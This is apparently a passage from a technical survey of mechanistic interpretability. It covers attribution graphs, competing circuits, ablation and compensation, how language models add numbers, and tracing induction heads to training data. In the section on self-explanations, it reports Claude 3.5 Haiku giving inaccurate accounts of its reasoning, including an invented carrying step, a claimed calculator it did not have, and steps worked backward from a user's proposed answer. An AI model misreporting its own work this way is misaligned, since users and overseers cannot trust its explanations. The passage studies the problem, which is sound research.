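Replacing the original model's MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. The 18-layer model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder.

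To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model further. At each point, they add an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make even a bad transcoder match.

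An *attribution graph* is a diagram of this corrected model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming connections. If a "say Austin" feature received 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 1 from "Dallas" and −0.5 from error terms, its input would be 7.5, over half of it from "Texas". A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

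Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", so the model apparently both works out the state and uses a memorised association.

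Because the graph describes a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could hardly produce the capital of California.

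These interventions are rather blunt. Suppressing features pushes them to negative values, which they never have in normal operation. Researchers change whole groups of features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues usually report the layer at which the change had the largest effect. More systematic checks gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. One layer after a change, the real model and the corrected replacement model responded similarly, but the differences accumulated over later layers, and predictions of the size of the effects became especially inaccurate.

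Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the method and chose the prompts themselves, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

The method also fails on the sentence about Aunt Sally. The graph connects "Sally" in the prompt directly to "Sally" in the output, without explaining why the model attended to that position. This is the interesting step in an induction head, and the graph omits it because the method takes the attention weights as given. Likewise, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the right answer but not how it selected that answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has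 since extended the graphs to explain attention weights as well. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have also worked together to replicate and extend attribution graphs.

Inactive features are a further problem. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so it may make up an answer because those features are inactive. A graph of active features leaves them out unless somebody already suspects that they matter.

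### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose that a circuit passes all the usual tests. Could a different circuit pass them too?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered this for networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

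They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had a total of 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, or about 536 each on average. Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

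As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Adding a neuron with no effect to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, which is harmless. But two algorithms that compute different intermediate steps are competing answers to the how-question, and it is awkward that both can get a perfect score on an intervention test.

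Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can say that an explanation only has to allow prediction and control, and that several explanations may do so equally well. That is enough for someone who wants to change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". People who want to know what the model computes need stricter criteria, and preferring the smallest circuit did not single one out in these experiments. Ideas from *causal abstraction* may help more, because it requires an explanation to account for all the states of the network and to justify leaving anything out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a network has a single ideal explanation, require an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer. This rules out a circuit that only gives the right output, but it may not decide between two logical interpretations of the same activations.

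The result may also not apply to language models. These were toy networks with a single simple task, and when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks than that. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In real language models, Li and Subramani's two search methods produced quite different circuits for the same task. Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of such a model, so we don't know how many would pass the tests. For now, a published circuit is best read as one of possibly many mechanisms that fit the tests, and it deserves more weight the more varied those tests were.

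### When other parts compensate

If several parts of a network can each support a behaviour, removing one may change very little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and might be expected to produce backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for many individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, though it was usually only partial.

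Ablation is misleading when other components compensate for the one removed. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, other components add 2 more than before, so the logit falls by only 1. The researcher would underestimate the head's contribution by a factor of three and might leave it out of the circuit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already working against it in the intact model, and that the ablation merely releases them. In their account, these components are not a backup that switches on when something breaks, though that is the obvious interpretation.

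They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements. In each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ, from 1 for the normal value through 0 for a value halfway between the true and false versions of a statement, to −1 for the value from the opposite version. They then measured how much each of a set of later units contributed to the correct verdict. A backup with a switch should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough, then rise. Most of the units followed a straight line:

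$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

With invented values of 1 for "own" and −2 for γ, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, where λ is 1, so it counts against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = −1. The unit responds to its input in the same way throughout, even though it appears to compensate as λ falls.

Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. They repeated the test on a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

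The result is new, and the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in other units. The straight line also holds only between −1 and 1, and a different smooth curve might fit as well. But the experiment does show that a single ablation cannot distinguish a switch from a counterweight, because one data point is compatible with both.

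It also shows that the common kinds of ablation are not interchangeable. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true version of a statement and 1 on the false version. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 3, removes the difference between the versions. Setting it to zero moves it past its value on the false version, to λ = −1.5, so a researcher who meant to delete the signal has reversed it.

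To account for compensation, researchers can vary the strength of an intervention, remove suspected backups together, and patch in both directions. A large drop in performance after ablation still shows that the intact model relied on the component, but a small drop shows much less because other components may have compensated.

### Changing the model and changing the data

Ablating a head and leaving out a document both answer a question of the form "what if this had been different?", but they keep different things fixed. A leave-one-out effect compares two training runs, so every parameter may differ. The effect of a component c compares two runs of the same trained model:

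$$\Delta_c = q(\theta) - q(\theta;\ a_c := a')$$

Here q is the output of interest. The training data and the parameters θ stay fixed, and only the activation $a_c$ takes a new value a′. (Researchers can also edit weights directly, again without retraining.) Measuring this effect takes one extra run of the network, and the result does not depend on a random seed for training. That is why mechanistic research can test thousands of interventions, while data attribution relies heavily on estimates.

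Disabling an induction head may stop a model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", but a model trained without that head from the start could still succeed, because another head might well have learned the same function. Explaining how the head works also does not show which texts led to its formation. A researcher would have to change the training data to find that out.

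## Addition as a test case for the three questions

Bommasani and colleagues used addition to illustrate their three questions in 2021, when they could only sketch possible answers. Researchers have since measured how well models add, searched training data for the causes, and worked out parts of the mechanism in several models. Most of the work on mechanisms concerns numbers below 100 and older models.

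### How accurately models add

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, cite an accuracy of 76.9% for the largest GPT-3 on two-digit sums with no worked examples in the prompt. Their own tests of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, show how much such a figure depends on the prompt. GPT-J answered 1.6% of questions like "What is 23 plus 18?" correctly without examples, but 88.2% when the prompt included two worked sums. More examples made little difference. When "#" replaced the word "plus", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples, it got only 7.8% right with two examples and 26.2% with sixteen.

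Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested addition on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. With instructions in the prompt, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Someone who tried only a prompt without examples might have concluded that GPT-J cannot add.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested addition in leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts that asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact limits are out of date.

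Accuracy also depends on whether the model writes out intermediate steps. Many recent models have a setting for this. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Addition, maximal reasoning | Addition, minimal or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4% | 74.6% |
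| Qwen3 235B | 92.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 72.2% |

The gap is even larger for multiplication, where GPT-5 scored 97.8% with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. The studies of mechanisms below examine how a model produces an answer immediately after the equals sign, so they are more relevant to the right-hand column than to the left.

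### Number frequencies and worked procedures

Razeghi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J's accuracy depends on its training text. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection used to train GPT-J. Then they subtracted the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth.

With two examples in the prompt, the gap for addition was 16.8 percentage points when sums were ranked by the frequency of the first number, and 21.7 points when they were ranked by how often both numbers occur within five words of each other. For multiplication, the gaps were 77.6 and 79.3 points. Even the rare numbers in these tests occur millions of times.

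Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned arithmetic should do about equally well on common and rare numbers. But they make no causal claim, and other factors could produce the gap in accuracy. Small and round numbers, for instance, are probably both more common in text and easier to add. A model could also have a general method of addition but poorly learned representations of rare numbers. The gap shows that accuracy is related to the training text, but not that the model memorised the sums.

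Researchers can use data attribution to look for the documents themselves. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC influence functions on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million 512-token pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions per model. None of the reasoning tasks was plain addition. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The influence scores covered the whole response, including the written steps.

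If a model looked up each answer, different questions should depend on different documents. Ruis and colleagues found that factual questions mostly did. But documents that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence others with different numbers. When they repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, they mostly found no such correlation. They do think some of the correlation between slope calculations comes from how the steps are formatted.

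They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers and found them for only 7.4% of the reasoning questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one, compared with 55% and 30% of the factual questions. Gaps in the sample do not fully explain the low reasoning figures, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions they found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the answer to an intermediate step, such as 7 − 4 = 3. They found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so the test gives better evidence about intermediate steps than about whole solutions.

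The influential documents often showed how to do a calculation. For questions about slopes, documents with the formula or code to compute it were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-coordinates by the difference between the x-coordinates. One would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from some documents and applied it to new numbers.

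The sample was a small part of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents with a stronger influence, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the fine-tuning data, even though they generated the responses with fine-tuned models, and they calculated influence only through the MLP blocks. To check the method, they removed influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples, but nobody has repeated this check on the pretraining data.

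*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports training experiments in which models learned more from language, code or mathematics if they had first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. "Procedural" means something different here, since the data doesn't explain how to calculate a slope. But the result shows that a model can learn something useful for mathematics from text that contains none of the answers.

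### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high accuracy.

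Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active and found that many follow a simple rule. For subtraction, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. In 226 − 68, it therefore makes 158 more likely, along with about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond when the result is divisible by 5, or when the first number is even. Only a few numbers satisfy many of these rules at once, and the correct answer gets the largest total increase. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

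To test the account, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on sums where it did not apply. They could also choose which neurons to disable from the numbers in a sum alone, and disabling those neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling neurons for other rules.

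Wrong answers had more relevant neurons than right ones, which is surprising if the model fails when too few rules apply. But those neurons raised the correct logit by slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues point out that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the categories may partly reflect what people find recognisable.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the way a model represents a number. In the three models they tested, they could describe the representation of a number a with nine quantities:

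$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

The first quantity grows steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position repeats every T steps. A point that moves around a circle while also moving forwards traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a generalised helix.

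Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

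Using several circles makes the calculation more robust to errors. The circle with period 100 would give both digits if it were perfectly precise, but one step on it is only 3.6°, so an error of 10° would put the answer off by almost three. On the circle with period 10, a step is 36°, so the same error would hardly matter.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked the representation by activation patching. Replacing a number's activations with the real ones from another prompt raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 on average. Replacing them with the nine-quantity helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09.

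Even in these models, for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. A more serious gap in the account of addition is that nobody has isolated the step in which the MLP blocks combine two angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the blocks use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not find this calculation in the network.

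### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed two paths at work in parallel:

1. On the rough path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the precise path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which in turn activates one for sums that end in 5.
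3. The paths come together at the output, where 95 is the number that best fits both conditions.

The rough path can be a few units off and still lead to the right answer. With an estimate of 92, the nearest number that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. An estimate of 88 would give 85 instead, so this mechanism should sometimes produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten. The mechanism has no separate step for carrying the 1, because the rough estimate already reflects the size of both numbers.

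The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Children memorise the same table at school, but they don't usually estimate the total while using it.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts overlap a good deal. The feature for a sum near 92 closely resembles Nikankin and colleagues' neurons for a range of results, and the feature for a final 5 closely resembles their rules about remainders. Both would be easy to read from a helix, since the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the steadily growing quantity gives the rough size.

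Neurons in GPT-J support this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers change, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that is active only near the top of a wave with period 5 will look as if it implements a rule about divisibility by 5. The two teams may therefore have described some of the same neurons, one by their inputs and the other by when they are active.

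The two accounts do disagree about whether the rules are connected. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection in which each neuron adds its own small contribution. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the network first builds a single representation of the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. The evidence for such a representation in GPT-J is fairly strong. At some layers, the helix for the sum alone preserved more of the effect of the real activations than a general summary with 27 dimensions did.

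It had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods a model combines. Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied the closely related Llama3-8B, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of model.

Researchers also disagree about which components perform the addition. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) likewise describes addition in terms of rough size and remainders, but finds that attention layers mainly handle the remainders. In GPT-J, by contrast, MLP blocks do most of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues note that the earlier work studied a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which could explain the difference.

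Other models probably add in other ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that whether circular representations emerged depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. When each number was a single token, the result also depended on the optimizer. So there is no single answer to how language models add, even if there is one for GPT-J.

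### What the model writes about its own method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "95", Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. The reply correctly includes the sum of 6 and 9, but it leaves out the rough estimate and adds a carrying step that the circuit does not have.

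Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, and separately learned to add from whatever changes to its parameters made its answers more accurate. The reply therefore has its own causes in the training data, which may have little to do with the causes of "95". This fits Bommasani and colleagues' warning that a model's explanations of itself may be plausible without being true.

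One sum is not much evidence about explanations in general, and the graph gives only a partial account. A written explanation can also match the mechanism. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote out its steps, and the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64, as it wrote. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. In another case, the user had proposed an answer, and Haiku produced intermediate steps that would lead to it. Researchers therefore need evidence from inside the model to find out whether a written explanation is accurate.

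### The same features outside sums

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a model has a general mechanism for addition. Once researchers have found the mechanism the model uses for plain sums, they can see whether the model also uses it as a step in word problems. If so, they can be more confident that the model has a general notion of addition.

Lindsey and colleagues found something close to this. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36.

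The researchers tested the journal case by replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the addition table to work out the last digit. The mechanism found in plain sums therefore does the same calculation in a very different text.

The model can also use a sum without writing it down. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for "4 + 5" push the model towards "9" by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the "4 + 5" features instead help produce the final answer, 27.

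On the question of one model or many, this is evidence for a shared but limited mechanism. The intervention involved only one entry in the addition table. Other parts of the network must recognise that the text calls for addition and select the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how these parts do so for journals, tables and measurements, and the parts could differ from one context to the next. Even for plain arithmetic problems, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

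Smaller models can reuse circuits more extensively when researchers control the training. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied a trained addition network into a larger one, then trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the inserted circuits for both operations. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model used the same circuit whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or as variables. Researchers built both models for these experiments, so the results show that a transformer can learn this kind of reuse, not that models trained on general text do.

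### A pair of numbers absent from training

Suppose that no training text contained the sum of 36 and 59 in any form. What would each answer lead us to expect?

Llama3.1-8B's measured accuracy suggests a 98% chance that it will add this pair correctly, if the pair is like the ones tested. It may not be, because the training text could have contained many of the sums the model got right. We also can't tell from the accuracy alone which pairs the model gets wrong.

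If the correlation Razeghi and colleagues found is causal, a model should do worse at adding two numbers that never occur together in its training data, even when each number is common. The results of Ruis and colleagues suggest instead that the missing sum would matter little if the data contained enough other text showing how to add. Neither study removed particular sums and retrained a model, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

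The mechanism allows a more specific prediction. If the parallel-path account is right, the model can learn the rough size from sums such as 37 + 58 and the last digit from sums such as 26 + 19. There are 200 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100 in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leaving out 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 would remove only two of them. The model should therefore still output 95. If it failed because its rough estimate was off, we should expect 85 or 105 rather than 94.

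A bag of heuristics should usually cover the new pair too, but this is less certain because a correct answer depends on how strongly each relevant neuron responds to that pair. Networks trained only on modular addition, where the total starts again from zero after a fixed number, provide direct evidence of success on new pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such a network developed a circuit that also worked for pairs it had not seen in training.

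These predictions apply only where the model uses the same mechanism. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so its success on two-digit sums is weak evidence that it can add three-digit numbers. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and almost none of them appear in any training set. A model has to split such numbers into several tokens and carry between them, and none of the three accounts explains how it does this.

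## Tracing a mechanism back to training data

Ruis and colleagues found documents that influence a model's calculations, and other researchers found components that add numbers. Neither result shows which training text led the network to develop those components. To find out, a researcher has to ask which documents made a particular component, such as an attention head, better at what it does, rather than which documents made an output such as "Canberra" more likely.

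Most of this research concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the prompt. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, they predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. Induction heads are convenient to study because they form early in pretraining, over a fairly short period, and a simple test shows how well a head is working.

### The influence of a text on one attention head

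In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) adapt the influence function to a single component. They first establish when the component forms. For an induction head, they show the model a random string of tokens twice in a row. At each token of the second copy, the head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy. Its average attention to that position is its *prefix-matching score*, which is about 0.1 before the head forms and rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 once the head works. They compute influence only for training text from around the time the head forms.

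Next they choose a probe f, a number that measures how well the head performs its function. For an induction head, f is the amount the head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token, again on random repeated strings. The tokens are random so that memorised word pairs can't help predict the next one.

Finally, they restrict every gradient and the curvature matrix to the head's own parameters, $\theta_h$. The score of a training text z is

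$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f(\theta)$$

where $\hat H$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature. Because f measures success rather than loss, a positive score means that extra weight on z should strengthen the head. Suppose the head had a single parameter with a curvature of 2, and f rose by 4 for each unit of that parameter. A text with a loss gradient of −3 pulls the parameter upwards and scores −(−3) × ½ × 4 = 6. A text with a gradient of 1 pulls it downwards and scores −2.

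A real head has four parameter matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The researchers also studied previous-token heads, using only the query and key matrices because the probe measures attention to the preceding token. When they used only those two matrices for induction heads, the selected text had less effect on the head. Apparently, text that helps a head learn where to attend does not always help it learn to copy.

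The restriction reduces the computation and filters out text that matters only to other parts of the model, but it also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a text may help the induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it relies on. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, whereas these heads form within the first two thousand steps, when the model is still changing fast. The scores alone would therefore be weak evidence, so the argument depends on retraining.

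### Deleting and duplicating the selected text

Chen and colleagues retrained four models from Pythia, a family of open models with a published training set and data order. The models had 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 that scored highest for one induction head. In one experiment, they effectively deleted these samples by ignoring their gradients during training. In another, they inserted a second copy of them at step 900. They repeated both experiments with random samples for comparison.

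Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction head in all four models, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. The researchers also measured how much the correct token's logit dropped when they disabled the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model. This measure ranked the experiments in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

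Chen and colleagues describe the selected samples as at most 10% of the data. That is a share of the samples they scored, not of the whole pretraining set. The share was slightly higher for the 160-million-parameter model, where they duplicated 100,000 of 819,200 samples, or about 12%.

The most important result for a why-question is that the heads reached similar final scores anyway. The selected text changed when a head formed, but not whether the model ended up with one, so the effect of removing the text depends on when one measures it. With invented numbers, a head might score 0.40 at step 1,500 with the text and 0.25 without it, but 0.45 at step 3,000 in both cases. Removing the text then lowers the score by 0.15 at step 1,500 and has no effect at step 3,000. These samples therefore don't explain why the finished model has an induction head.

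The experiments do not show that the model would form the head without any text of this kind. Chen and colleagues intervened only during the formation period, so similar text later in training could have compensated. They also found influential samples spread evenly through that period, with no cluster just before the head appeared. Replacing the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps worked better than replacing them with random ones. The head continued to develop even when they randomly masked 95% of the samples. They conclude that a head builds up steadily over a large amount of text, and that influential samples speed this up.

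### Repetitive text

The highest-ranked samples were full of long-range repetition. Many came from XML files or from LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents, and others were database records and programs. One consisted only of the string "Aczg" repeated. In an XML file of colour settings, for example, long blocks of encoded data recur almost unchanged under different headings. A model can predict such a block only by copying it from earlier in the file, which is what an induction head does.

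Inferring a cause from a property that the top samples share is risky, as the experiments with grammatical constructions showed, but the inference has better support here. Chen and colleagues inserted control samples that matched the selected ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and predictability. The controls had less effect than the selected samples, so repetition of short phrases does not fully account for the scores. Samples selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened other induction heads, which suggests that they matter to the mechanism in general.

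The researchers then tested the pattern without the original text. They gave the top 2,000 samples from the 14-million-parameter model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The table shows prefix-matching scores at the end of the formation period, with and without this synthetic text.

| Model | Ordinary training | With synthetic text |
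|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

This is good evidence that the structure of the text matters more than its subject. On the largest model, templates from the smallest model worked even better than the largest model's own, which gave 0.521. In the 14-million-parameter model, the synthetic text beat the selected natural text with up to 50,000 added samples but fell behind at 100,000, probably because the templates became monotonous.

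Chen and colleagues also ran the method on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and lists of similar search phrases, which the researchers interpret as a more abstract kind of repetition. Computing the scores is feasible at that size, taking 384 GPU-hours for the larger model. But the researchers did not retrain either model, so these runs don't show that the samples caused anything.

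Larger models may also be harder to study because their induction heads can respond differently to the same intervention. In the 160-million-parameter model, the intervention greatly weakened some induction heads and strengthened others. A researcher who tracks only one head could mistake this redistribution for a change in the whole mechanism.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt to improve its later predictions. Chen and colleagues measured it by subtracting the average loss over the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss at the 500th. A more negative result means the model benefits more from the earlier text. In-context learning and the induction heads both developed more slowly when they deleted the selected samples and faster when they duplicated them.

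This is direct evidence that the selected text affects both induction heads and in-context learning. Chen and colleagues go further and call it direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that a common cause remains possible. Repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use earlier context, and induction heads may be only one of them. Disabling the heads in a trained model is a cleaner test of what they contribute. Crosbie and Shutova did this in 2025 and found that the model got worse at learning from a few examples in its prompt.

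### Properties of the data as a whole

No small set of documents is responsible for induction heads, so it may be more useful to ask what the training set as a whole must be like. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked this about in-context learning in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their models are now outdated, but later studies still use the ideas.

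Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels or copy them from earlier in the sequence. The test used new characters with random labels, so a model could label them correctly only by copying. Models learned to copy when the training data was *bursty*, meaning that a character tended to occur several times in one sequence and then not for a while, and when there were many rare characters. In most experiments, models that copied better memorised worse. Models did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as with words in a language.

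Chan and colleagues did not look for induction heads, and the ability they measured may depend on other components. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that Yin and Steinhardt attribute learning from a few examples to a different set of heads. Aoyama and colleagues therefore studied induction heads directly, in language models trained from scratch.

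Two settings turned out to predict when the heads form: the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before the heads begin to form is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

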